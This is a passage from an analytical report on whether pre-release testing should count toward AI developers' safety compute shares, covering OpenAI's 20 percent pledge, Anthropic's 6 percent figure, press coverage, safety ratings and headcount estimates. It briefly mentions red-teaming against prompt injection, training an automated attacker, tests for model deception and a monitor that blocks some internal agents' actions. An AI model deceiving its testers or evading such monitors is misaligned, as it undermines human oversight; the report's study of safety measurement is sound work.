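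The most workable approach is probably to decide whether a run is safety work by its purpose, judged by what the test can find. A developer could then state whether the run protects customers, outsiders or both, and divide runs that also measure ordinary performance according to the extra cost of the safety testing. This would count red-teaming against data theft as safety work. Some sceptics won't like that, but they could subtract it.

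### A category of its own

A third position is that testing should have its own category, separate from safety spending and product costs, as appraisal does in cost-of-quality accounting. The main advantage is that a figure for all testing would be much easier to audit than a figure for testing done for safety. An auditor could use a developer's computer logs to confirm that a run tested a model and how many chip-hours it took, but couldn't learn from them why the developer wanted the result.

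The Swedish surveys offer some evidence for this. The 1997 survey had a separate section for spending on managing and saving resources. A later survey dropped it, and many companies reported energy-saving equipment as environmental protection. Johansson thought such reporting had probably increased because the separate section was gone, though he didn't measure the change. His explanation is plausible, because people who find no suitable box for a cost on a form will put it in the nearest one that makes them look good. An AI developer that could report its testing only as "safety" or "capabilities" would have the same temptation.

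A separate category for testing doesn't settle the original question, because anyone calculating a safety share must still decide whether to include that category. If the category is reported as a single number, it also combines virology tests with coding benchmarks. And it requires a new line between testing and training, which would again make GPT-Red hard to classify.

The environmental classification suggests a way around the second problem. It lists measurement separately within each area, such as air or wastewater, so a reader can add up all spending on measurement or all spending on air. A developer could divide its testing in the same way. Suppose it reports $3 million for tests of harm to outsiders, $2 million for tests of harm to customers and $5 million for tests of ordinary performance. Someone who counts only the protection of outsiders would use $3 million, someone who counts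 all safety would use $5 million, and someone who counts all testing would use $10 million. Attacker training would need a separate line because, at the hypothetical $40 million used earlier, it would be four times as large as the other three lines combined.

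## What have AI developers counted in their own safety figures?

In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of compute to safety. Anthropic measured the share it gave to safety during one week in July 2026 at about 6 percent. The two percentages are of very different totals, and OpenAI has given more than one description of what its promise covers.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out how people could control a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any human. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

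The company said this compute was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its chief research bet but also expected many other teams to contribute, from developing new methods to applying them in deployment. So, strictly speaking, the company pledged the compute to the problem rather than to the new team.

Most testing before release has little to do with that problem. A virology test measures what a person could do with the current model, and red-teaming against prompt injection is meant to guard against theft. Tests for deception are the strongest candidates for inclusion, since a method that catches today's models might also work on much more capable ones. Someone reading the announcement in 2023 could reasonably have expected a few tests to count, but not most.

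Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received close to that share. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team got a much smaller amount through the regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused it extra capacity between budget meetings. By the time the article appeared, Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25.

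One of Kahn's sources said nobody had clearly defined how to calculate the 20 percent. The team didn't know whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the compute in the final year.

These readings lead to very different amounts. In an invented example, if the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 million chip-hours a year, and its total supply doubled every year, it would have 1.5 billion chip-hours over four years.

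| Reading of the pledge | Years 1 to 3 (million chip-hours) | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20 a year | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5 percent every year | 5 a year | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 a year | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had in 2023, so the pledge didn't grow as the company bought more chips. In this example, OpenAI could keep its "20 percent" promise with 1.3 percent of its compute. Under the last reading, it would also be on schedule if it gave the safety work almost no compute for three years.

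Kahn's sources were all anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment. But Leike had said publicly after resigning that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed mainly about when the problem began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start.

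This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't treat the pledge as a budget for the Superalignment team. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the pledge, since the four years run until July 2027 and other teams' work could count toward it.

### How the pledge grew wider

After Leike's resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted their views on safety. By Kahn's account, they put much more weight on testing models then under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. They called for "rigorous testing" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". In the passages he quotes, they didn't explain what counted toward the 20 percent. People who see testing as central to safety would presumably want to count it. The more closely a company combines safety with capabilities, the harder it is to calculate a separate share for either.

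In July 2024, five US senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to give 20 percent of its computing resources to "research on AI safety" and, if not, what the real percentage was (Senator Schatz's office, 2024).

The senators had already changed the pledge slightly, leaving out the limit to compute secured by July 2023 and replacing superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general. They also asked about testing separately, including whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release and whether government agencies could test its next major model. This suggests they thought of the 20 percent as compute for research and didn't expect OpenAI to meet that figure with release tests.

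OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It said it had always intended the pledge for "safety efforts" throughout the company, not for a single team, and was still upholding it. In that part of its reply, OpenAI did not say how much compute it had used so far.

| Statement | What the compute was for | Would testing before release count? |
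|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, 2023 | Superintelligence alignment | Some tests for misaligned behaviour |
| The senators' question, 2024 | Research on AI safety | Possibly the development of new tests, but probably not routine ones |
| OpenAI's reply, 2024 | Safety efforts across the company | Probably most tests for serious harm |

OpenAI had a fair point about the team, because its original announcement did expect other teams to contribute. But its 2024 reply also broadened the purpose of the compute, which had been limited to work on superintelligence, so that it could include work such as stopping ChatGPT from giving harmful medical advice.

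OpenAI doesn't appear to have defined "safety efforts" since then, or to have said whether they include testing before release. But it describes GPT-Red and HealthBench as safety work, which suggests a broad definition that would probably include training an automated attacker and might even include a general benchmark.

A broad definition could include items much larger than tests. Many developers run filters that check customers' conversations for dangerous requests, and these filters use more compute as the number of customers grows. In the fourth year of the example above, OpenAI would have 800 million chip-hours. If half of them served customers and filters took 2 percent of that half, the filters would use 8 million chip-hours, which is 40 percent of what OpenAI owed under either of the smaller readings. The company could therefore meet a good part of its pledge just by gaining customers.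 Ordinary evaluations use too little compute to have the same effect.

### Anthropic's sample week

On 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic released three sets of figures about its own work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well the company can oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

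About 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when that compute advanced safety and capability equally.

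Anthropic's rule resembles the main-purpose rule, with ties going to capability. It gives a lower figure than counting ties as safety would, but a stricter rule is possible, since a run that was mostly about safety presumably counted in full. Suppose 3 percent of a week's compute served only safety, 3 percent served mostly safety, 4 percent served safety and capability equally, and the rest served mainly or only capability. Anthropic's rule would give a safety share of 6 percent. Counting only pure safety work would give 3 percent, and adding the ties to Anthropic's figure would give 10 percent.

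Under this rule, a pre-release virology test would clearly be safety work, and a coding benchmark would be capability work. The machine-learning competitions seem to serve both purposes equally, so they would count as capability work. How red-teaming against prompt injection would be classified depends on whether Anthropic regards protecting a customer's files as safety or as part of making a capable agent.

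Soni doesn't mention evaluations or red-teaming, so it's unclear whether the 6 percent includes these tests. Including them would make little difference over a whole year. In the earlier worked example, the tests for one release cost $3.8 million, or 0.09 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's R&D compute in 2025. Adding or removing that amount would change the safety share from 6 percent to 6.1 or 5.9.

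Testing could matter more over a single week, because developers do much of it shortly before a release. Anthropic's R&D compute for 2025 is estimated at about $79 million a week. Tests worth $3.8 million would take 1.2 percent of that weekly compute if spread evenly over four weeks, or 4.8 percent if all run in one week. Anthropic's 2026 budget was probably much larger, which would lower both percentages. But the company published the system card for Claude Opus 5 in the same month as its sample week, so testing may have been unusually heavy that week. A sample of several months would be much more informative.

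The 12 percent figure needs some care too, because it covers only part of the same R&D compute. Call the AI-driven part *a*. The safety work inside it takes 0.12*a* of all R&D compute, which can't be more than the 6 percent that all safety work takes. So *a* can't be more than about half. The safety share of the remaining research is

(0.06 − 0.12*a*) / (1 − *a*)

Because AI-driven research had a higher safety share, the share for all other research must have been below 6 percent. If AI-driven research took 20 percent of R&D compute, for example, the safety share of the rest would be 4.5 percent. If it took 40 percent, the share would be 2 percent.

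It is less clear why AI-driven research would have a larger safety share. One possible reason is that testing is easy to hand over to AI, since an agent can attack a model thousands of times with little human help. If so, red-teaming could make up a good part of the 12 percent, but this is a guess.

BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also warned against reading too much into compute, because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A team that spends a month thinking about how a model might deceive its testers could use less compute than an engineer who reruns a benchmark overnight.

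### How the figures changed in the press

Several news outlets reported Anthropic's percentages, and they didn't agree about what the percentages meant.

Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Bloomberg) reports that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's "computing resources" went toward "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the same account as Soni and adds the dates of the sample week, 13 to 20 July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) also gives the 6 percent figure, but reports that AI-driven research made up 12 percent of all R&D compute.

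| Outlet | The 6 percent | The 12 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, Mint and BusinessToday | Safety work's share of AI R&D compute | Safety work's share of compute for AI-driven R&D |
| Bloomberg | Low end of safety monitoring's share of computing resources | High end of the same share |
| EconoTimes | Safety work's share of AI R&D compute | AI-driven R&D's share of AI R&D compute |

One of the three changes in Bloomberg's version is to replace R&D compute with computing resources in general, which most readers would take to include the chips used to serve customers. If Anthropic used half its compute for R&D, safety work at 6 percent of R&D compute would be 3 percent of the total, and a reader who took Bloomberg's range literally would overestimate safety's share of the total by a factor of two to four.

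This version also turns two separate figures into a range. The overall share was about 6 percent, and the 12 percent figure applied to only one part of the research, but a range of 6 to 12 percent suggests that the overall share might be 9. Ghaffary hints at the difference with a phrase about the type of research, though a hurried reader could easily miss it.

The change from safety work to safety monitoring matters most for the question of testing, because monitoring usually means watching a system while it operates, which leaves out alignment research and most tests before release. Ghaffary may have combined two of Anthropic's measurements, since the company also reported how it monitors its own agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. A monitor screened every action before the agents carried it out and blocked about one decision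 in 47,000, or more than 20,000 of the billion-plus decisions they made that month. Screening agents already working inside the company is a useful precaution, but it isn't the same as testing a model to decide whether to release it.

The 12 percent is probably a safety share, as Soni, Mint and BusinessToday all describe it. EconoTimes describes it as a figure about automation, not safety, but Soni's account of the rise from 6 to 12 percent makes sense only if both percentages measure the same thing. The three matching accounts are weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because all the outlets were summarising one post by Anthropic.

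These errors would be easy to make with any percentage reported for safety, because a percentage looks complete even when readers aren't told what it is a percentage of. A reporter with room for one sentence will tend to cut "of AI R&D compute" before cutting the number.

### Can anyone compare 20 percent with 6?

OpenAI's 20 percent and Anthropic's 6 percent are shares of different totals, so they don't show that OpenAI promised safety more than three times as much compute as Anthropic gave it. OpenAI pledged a share of the compute it had secured by a date in 2023, while Anthropic's figure is a share of the R&D compute it used in one week in 2026. In the invented example, OpenAI's pledge came to between 1.3 and 5.3 percent of all its compute over four years. If half of Anthropic's compute went to R&D, its safety work would take 3 percent of its total, which is within that range, so under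 these assumptions we can't tell which company devoted a larger share of its compute to safety.

The companies also treat mixed work differently. Anthropic has a rule for it that lowers its own safety figure. OpenAI gave the senators no rule in its answer about the pledge, so it is free to count GPT-Red, release tests and perhaps a good deal of ordinary product work toward the pledge. Anthropic's figure is smaller and covers only a week, but it is much more useful for judging whether testing inflates a safety share.

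Anthropic would like other developers to publish similar measurements regularly, but BusinessToday notes that the company acknowledged there is no standard method. Without one, some companies could include pre-release tests in their share while others leave them out.

Anthropic also plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations to verify its safety practices and monitor measurements like these. It would give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessors have. An evaluator who can read the plan for a run and talk to the people who ordered it is much more likely to be able to tell whether the run was mainly for safety than an auditor who has only computer logs. Anthropic would still have to tell the evaluators which definition to check against.

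### What investors see

In October 2026 Anthropic publicly filed an S-1, the prospectus that a company gives US regulators before it sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the company wants to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. In his view, the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. None of his ten main takeaways is about a figure for safety spending.

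That is partly a judgment about tone, and Mowshowitz worries about AI risk much more than a typical investor does. But the incentive he describes is plausible. A high safety share makes Anthropic look responsible when it talks to the public about slowing down AI, but investors may see the same share as money that earns no return. With them, the company has more reason to present testing as part of making a product that businesses will trust.

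The accounting rules don't require Anthropic to report testing or safety on a separate line, so it doesn't have to choose whether to count testing as safety spending or as a product cost. Any safety figure it gave investors would be voluntary.

A separate line for testing is also unlikely because the sums are so small. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. The $3.8 million of tests in the worked example would be about 0.02 percent of that, far too little for most investors to care about. Safety work as a whole would cost much more. At 6 percent of the R&D compute that Epoch estimates for 2025, it would come to about $246 million a year before salaries, and the amount would rise with the company's budget. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. If half of that eventually went to R&D, each percent of R&D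 compute used for safety would cost $4 billion.

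## How do outside ratings, researchers and critics classify testing?

Outsiders can't see developers' computer logs, so they judge safety by evidence such as published test results, written policies, research papers and staff numbers. Most treat testing for serious harm as safety work. They disagree more about which tests deserve credit, and hardly any try to measure how much compute the tests use.

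### Safety ratings

The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. Each decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

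The experts grade testing mainly in a domain called Risk Assessment. Three of its indicators concern a company's own tests: whether it evaluates dangerous capabilities, how well it brings those capabilities out, and whether it runs trials to measure how much a model helps people do harm. The other three concern work by outsiders, including testing before release and rewards for people who report flaws. The institute counts red-teaming by specialists as evidence about dangerous capabilities, including Anthropic's work with nine biologists and two chemists on Claude Opus 4.7.

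The institute puts safety research in another domain, Existential Safety, along with companies' plans for controlling very advanced AI. It counts papers relevant to extreme risks, including those on how to evaluate dangerous capabilities, but not model cards, where developers often report test results for a particular release. If OpenAI published a new method for detecting deception, the paper would count as research, while using the method to test Astra would count as risk assessment, and both could improve OpenAI's safety grade.

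| Company | Risk Assessment | Existential Safety | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | D | 40 |
| Meta | D+ | F | 9 |
| xAI | D- | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | F | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai | F | F | 0 |

The leading companies do better on testing than on existential safety, but the overall grades would barely change if testing didn't count. On a scale where an A is worth 4, leaving out Risk Assessment would raise the average of Anthropic's letter grades from 2.55 to 2.60 and lower OpenAI's from 2.10 to 2.06. (The published scores are a little higher, 2.66 and 2.28, probably because the institute averaged the grades before rounding them to letters.)

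None of the 37 indicators measures a company's own safety compute or safety budget. The nearest one covers support for outside researchers, including grants and compute. The institute also surveyed the companies, asking who tested their models, what access the testers had and how many technical staff work on safety, but its questions about testing and safety teams didn't cover the cost of the work. Five companies replied, and in the published answers only Z.ai gave a number for its safety staff, "10+".

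OpenAI told the institute that it gives outside testers free credits, as needed, to run its models. The compute those credits pay for is also testing compute, but a company that counted only its own teams' runs would leave it out.

In its survey question about staff, the Future of Life Institute asks companies to distinguish "immediate product safety", such as preventing jailbreaks, from more fundamental research, such as studying a model's internal workings. It lists dangerous-capability evaluations among its examples of technical safety research. Under this division, training an attacker like GPT-Red would probably be product safety, and developing a new virology test would be closer to research. The institute counts both as safety, so people can call a test product work without denying that it is safety work.

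How a company presents a test can also affect how the institute classifies it. CyberGym is a benchmark in which a model tries to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. The institute counts it as part of Anthropic's cyber risk assessment, but when Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model had scored 43.2 percent, the institute called this "not related to risk assessment". The difference is sensible, since Anthropic used the result to judge risk and Z.ai seems to have used it to show what its model could do. But the two runs would look much alike in a computer log. If the institute judged a test by what it can find, as Eurostat judges environmental equipment, both runs would fall into the same category.

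SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates companies' written policies instead of their test results. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks using 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs that process, so spending isn't one of the main headings. The Future of Life Institute borrows this structure for one of its six rating domains and lists red-teaming there as a way to identify risks. A company can therefore earn credit for a policy that promises testing, and again for doing the tests. SaferAI still maintains its ratings and updated them in July 2026.

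AI Lab Watch seems to be inactive. In *I made a new safety scorecard* (May 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the site, announced a redesigned scorecard and a separate website about companies' dangerous-capability evaluations. He believed the second site was more or less the only analysis of those evaluations. As of July 2026, neither site had been updated since September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

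In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a forum version of the announcement, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" but thought they were better than any existing substitute. He saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. His list of safety research has outlasted the scorecard because the institute extended it for its own count of papers. So he too treats evaluation as safety work and tracks the tests separately from the research.

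### Counting papers and people

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tries to measure safety effort from publications. It covers 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 onward, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 onward and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onward. A language model read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a trend for each company. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The author called Anthropic's decline the biggest surprise.

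This method has no category for evaluation, so the language model uses a testing paper's title to classify it as safety, capabilities or something else. Suppose the model gives a paper about a cyberattack benchmark a 45 percent chance of being about safety, 40 percent for capabilities and 15 percent for something else. The 45 percent rounds down to zero, so the paper doesn't count as safety work. Ten such papers would add nothing to a company's safety total, although their safety probabilities add up to 4.5 papers.

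The analysis also seems to have missed a separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. The total is incomplete because developers keep most of the research that improves their best models private. The author acknowledges that the analysis's biggest fault is that it counts every publication equally, although a paper in an index and a post on a company's front page are quite different.

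By contrast, the Future of Life Institute lists a growing number of Anthropic safety papers, with 7 in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. Both results could be right, because safety papers' share of Anthropic's posts would fall if its other posts grew faster.

Publication counts are a very poor measure of the compute used for testing. A paper on a new evaluation counts once, even if the developer then runs the evaluation on fifty checkpoints.

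Others have measured safety work by headcount. For her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) asked AI companies how many of their staff worked on safety. They declined to say, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or at most 3.4 percent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees.

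Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It defined safety broadly, including security work and efforts to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also counted temporary safety fellows and bug-bounty participants, who earn rewards for finding flaws. Olson doesn't say how the firm treated staff who run evaluations, though such a broad definition would presumably include many of them. Bug-bounty participants do a kind of testing, but most of them probably aren't employees, so some of the 373 may not be among the 11,000.

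OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic objected that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". It said considerably more than the estimated 119 employees work mainly on making advanced AI less risky. OpenAI described its safety teams as large and growing, Google DeepMind said people across the company contributed, and xAI didn't respond.

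The companies' objection is reasonable because people, like computers, can do dual-purpose work. Suppose Anthropic has 119 full-time safety staff and another 1,000 employees who each spend a tenth of their time on safety. It could report its safety staff as 119 people, 219 full-time equivalents or 1,119 people. But readers can't check a company's objection to an outside estimate if the company won't publish a better one.

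A narrower definition gives much lower numbers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists the equivalent of 30 full-time technical safety staff at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Subtracting Anthropic's 119 from Glass.ai's total leaves 254 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, more than five times the combined 45. Recent hiring and xAI's staff may explain some of the gap, but the definition probably explains most of it, because the lower figures seem to cover only teams that do technical safety research full time.

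How people classify testing could matter more for staff numbers than for compute. Ordinary evaluations use little compute, but people have to design the tests and interpret the results. If 40 of Anthropic's 119 safety staff worked on evaluations (the 40 is an invented figure), calling their work a product cost would reduce the count of safety staff by about a third.

### Proposals for a minimum share

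Some researchers want developers to give safety a minimum share of their resources. Gan (2026) mentions two such proposals in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* before setting out his own model.

In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that developers spend a third or more of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Tests for biological weapons risks seem to count as safety, and "ethical use" might cover tests for bias or privacy. Because the proposal concerns budgets, it includes salaries as well as compute.

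Counting tests as safety spending wouldn't bring a large developer much closer to a third. A third of Anthropic's estimated R&D compute for 2025 would be about $1.4 billion, and the tests in the earlier worked example would cover roughly 0.3 percent of that.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for "transparent safety research". The proposal would also limit which models developers can use for research and cap risk each month. The phrase "transparent safety research" is narrower than Bengio's wording. It would probably exclude confidential release tests as not transparent and routine regression tests as not research, but it could well cover a published study of a new evaluation method.

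Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers where extra safety compute should come from. His model follows a developer from when AI can automate coding until it outperforms top experts. The developer initially uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The 5 percent is a starting assumption for a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's work, and Gan doesn't present it as a target.

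Gan's 5 percent is also a share of all compute, including what customers use, so it can't be compared directly with the 6 percent of R&D compute that Anthropic reported for its sample week. As a share of R&D compute, Gan's figure would be 5 / (50 + 5), or about 9 percent, which is higher than Anthropic's.

In the model, the speed of capability research depends on the square root of the compute it receives. Suppose a regulator doubles safety's share of compute to 10 percent by cutting capability research from 50 percent to 45. Research at any given level of capability then runs at √(45/50), or about 95 percent, of its earlier speed. Because the developer's total compute doubles every six months, the transition takes about 18.6 months instead of 18. If the five points came from customers' share instead, there would be no delay, but customers would lose a ninth of their compute.

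A delay also harms customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will eventually free up. In Gan's baseline, taking extra safety compute from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research if customers will receive more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the transition. Below that level, capability research should give up some compute as well.

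In a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, taking compute from customers and spending more of it early cuts the chance to 51 percent. If the initial chance is 25 percent, the same change cuts it to 14 percent. Gan says these numbers follow from judgments about risk and aren't estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

Gan's results also depend on the assumption that safety compute builds knowledge that reduces every later risk. Developing a better method for detecting deception would build such knowledge, but rerunning an old regression test mostly wouldn't, even if the test prevented a bad release. If a regulator let developers meet their safety share with routine tests, the benefit would probably be smaller than Gan calculates.

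Gan accepts that safety research is difficult to tell from capability research and that safety work can advance capabilities. He notes that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. This wouldn't help much in identifying testing, because most evaluations involve running a model and would look like ordinary customer use. Training an automated attacker, meanwhile, might look like capability research.

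### Safety work, product work or publicity?

The Future of Life Institute argues that dangerous-capability tests are core safety work. It says market forces are often enough to handle routine risks, while the gravest threats from advanced AI "require deliberate foresight". Companies that don't test for those threats may leave society with dangers that nobody is managing. This argument is close to the counterfactual criterion, so it gives more support for counting virology tests as safety work than for counting data-theft tests.

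Its reviewers also wanted companies to test more and earlier, and criticised the lack of trials measuring how much the companies' flagship models help people do harm. OpenAI told the institute that outside safety tests had finished only after the model was widely used inside the company. The index recommends evaluating the risks of internal use before it begins, which suggests that release tests are more than a check on what customers receive.

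One reviewer for the same index thought companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and didn't explain how they chose the risks. The index says this exposes companies to a charge of "safety-washing", or "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when they differ little on the largest risks. On that view, test results are partly advertising. But the criticism is about what companies test and how they use the results, and two reviewers praised OpenAI for covering the broadest range of risks.

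In another comment, reviewers came closer to calling safety tests product work. They said that passing public benchmarks for things like resistance to harmful requests amounts to clearing "basic functionality". That seems fair for a test of whether a chatbot refuses an obviously criminal request, since any company selling a chatbot to the public would want it to pass. It applies much less well to a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

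Olson is sceptical of safety as a brand and argues that the real measure of a company's commitment is where it spends its money. She reports that former staff have rarely seen companies hold models back over safety concerns. She doesn't say that release tests are publicity, but if they almost never affect a release, they are weaker evidence that a company is willing to give anything up. Her column appeared in March 2026, before OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the former staff's experience may be a poor guide to what companies do now.

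A person can also consider testing essential and still think companies do it badly. Stein-Perlman, who built a website about companies' evaluations, published a post in June 2025 titled *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. On that view, a safety compute share is flawed because it gives a developer as much credit for a poor test as for a good one that uses the same number of chip-hours.

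## How far can counting all testing inflate a safety share, and what would limit it?

A developer can raise its safety share without running a single new test, by counting tests it already runs. Let *R* be the compute it uses for safety research, *T* the compute for testing that it calls safety work, and *C* the total it measures against. The reported share is

share = (*R* + *T*) / *C*

Without testing, the safety share would be *R*/*C*. Counting testing raises it to (*R* + *T*)/*C*, which is 1 + *T*/*R* times as large, whatever the total *C*. A developer that uses as much compute for testing as for safety research doubles its share by counting both.

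### One developer, three answers

A hypothetical developer uses 100 million chip-hours a year for R&D, including 2 million for safety research. It releases four models a year. It uses 250,000 chip-hours per model for hazard testing, meaning tests for serious harm such as help with biological weapons, and another 750,000 per model for quality testing, such as coding benchmarks and checks for factual errors. Serving customers takes a further 100 million chip-hours a year.

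| What counts as safety | *T* (million chip-hours) | 1 + *T*/*R* | Share of R&D compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research only | 0 | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Research and hazard testing | 1 | 1.5 | 3% | 1.5% |
| Research and all testing | 4 | 3 | 6% | 3% |

The developer could report anything from 1 to 6 percent without misstating a single chip-hour.

Suppose that next year the developer releases eight models instead of four and runs every test twice as long. Testing grows from 4 million to 16 million chip-hours. If the extra compute comes out of capability research, the safety share under the widest definition rises from 6 to 18 percent, although safety research hasn't grown. Even if total R&D compute doubles to 200 million chip-hours, that share rises to 9 percent, while the share for safety research alone falls from 2 percent to 1. The longer tests may be worthwhile,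 but readers couldn't tell from the headline number whether the developer was testing more carefully or just releasing more often.

The example exaggerates how much compute testing uses. At the earlier estimate of about 0.1 percent of a large developer's R&D compute per release, four releases would add about 0.4 percentage points, which is little next to a share like Anthropic's 6 percent. But a developer of the same size that put only 0.1 percent into safety research could report 0.5 percent, five times as much. The wide definition therefore raises the reported share proportionally most for developers that do the least safety research. In this comparison, the first developer's share falls from 60 times the second's to about 13 times.

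A company can also inflate its safety share by choosing a smaller total. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, so that outsiders can check whether a promised slowdown is real. In their sample disclosure, R&D that improves capabilities takes 64 percent of all compute, other R&D takes 4 percent, classifiers that check for misuse take 4 percent, customers use 21 percent, and 7 percent sits idle. If all the other R&D were safety work, the company could report its safety share as 5.9 percent of R&D compute or 4 percent of all compute. Counting the classifiers as safety work would raise the share of all compute to 8 percent, and also leaving idle chips out of the total would raise it to 8.6 percent.

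### Meta's billions

A social media company has already reported a large safety total under a loose label. In September 2021, Facebook reported in *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021) that it had invested more than $13 billion in "teams and technology" for safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working in that area. That November, after renaming itself Meta, the company reported in *Helping People Have Safe Experiences Is Best for Our Business* (2021) a figure of more than $5 billion for that year alone, and claimed that no other tech company spent as much, even adjusted for scale.

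The label covered a lot of routine work. According to Arise News' *Facebook Spent $13bn on Safety And Security Since 2016*, the 40,000 included outside contractors who moderate content. Facebook had also placed safety teams inside its product teams, which makes it hard to separate safety spending from product development. Moderation protects people, but a social network also needs it to keep users and advertisers, as the title of Meta's November post suggests. The headline totals don't separate moderation from research into the harm the company's products might do.

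Critics were mostly interested in results. Facebook announced the $13 billion days after the Wall Street Journal reported that it had failed to fix problems its own researchers had found, according to The Business Standard's *Facebook spent over $13 bln on safety, security since 2016*. The newspaper reported that Facebook had played down Instagram's effects on young users and responded weakly when employees raised alarms about human traffickers. Meta's figures on outcomes addressed these criticisms more directly than a spending total could. For example, it reported that hate speech made up about 5 in every 10,000 views of content, roughly half the level of three quarters earlier. Outcome figures also need careful reading. Of the hate speech it removed, Meta said it found 97 percent before anyone reported it, but that percentage leaves out any hate speech it never removed.

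The total's later growth is hard to explain. Meta's undated page *Preventing Election Interference* puts it at more than $20 billion since 2016. In October 2024, Meta's head of public policy for Canada told a parliamentary committee that it was more than $50 billion, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca (2024). Going from $13 billion to $50 billion in those three years would have required spending about $12 billion a year, more than twice Meta's 2021 rate, while its safety workforce stayed at 40,000. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell whether spending rose that much, Meta widened the definition, or the executive got the number wrong.

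Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in "AI safety" over five years. That minimum averages $200 million a year, less than the $246 million that Anthropic's safety compute alone would cost annually at its estimated 2025 budget. Unless the billion is extra money or covers a narrower kind of safety work, the minimum is less than Anthropic probably spends already.

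### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

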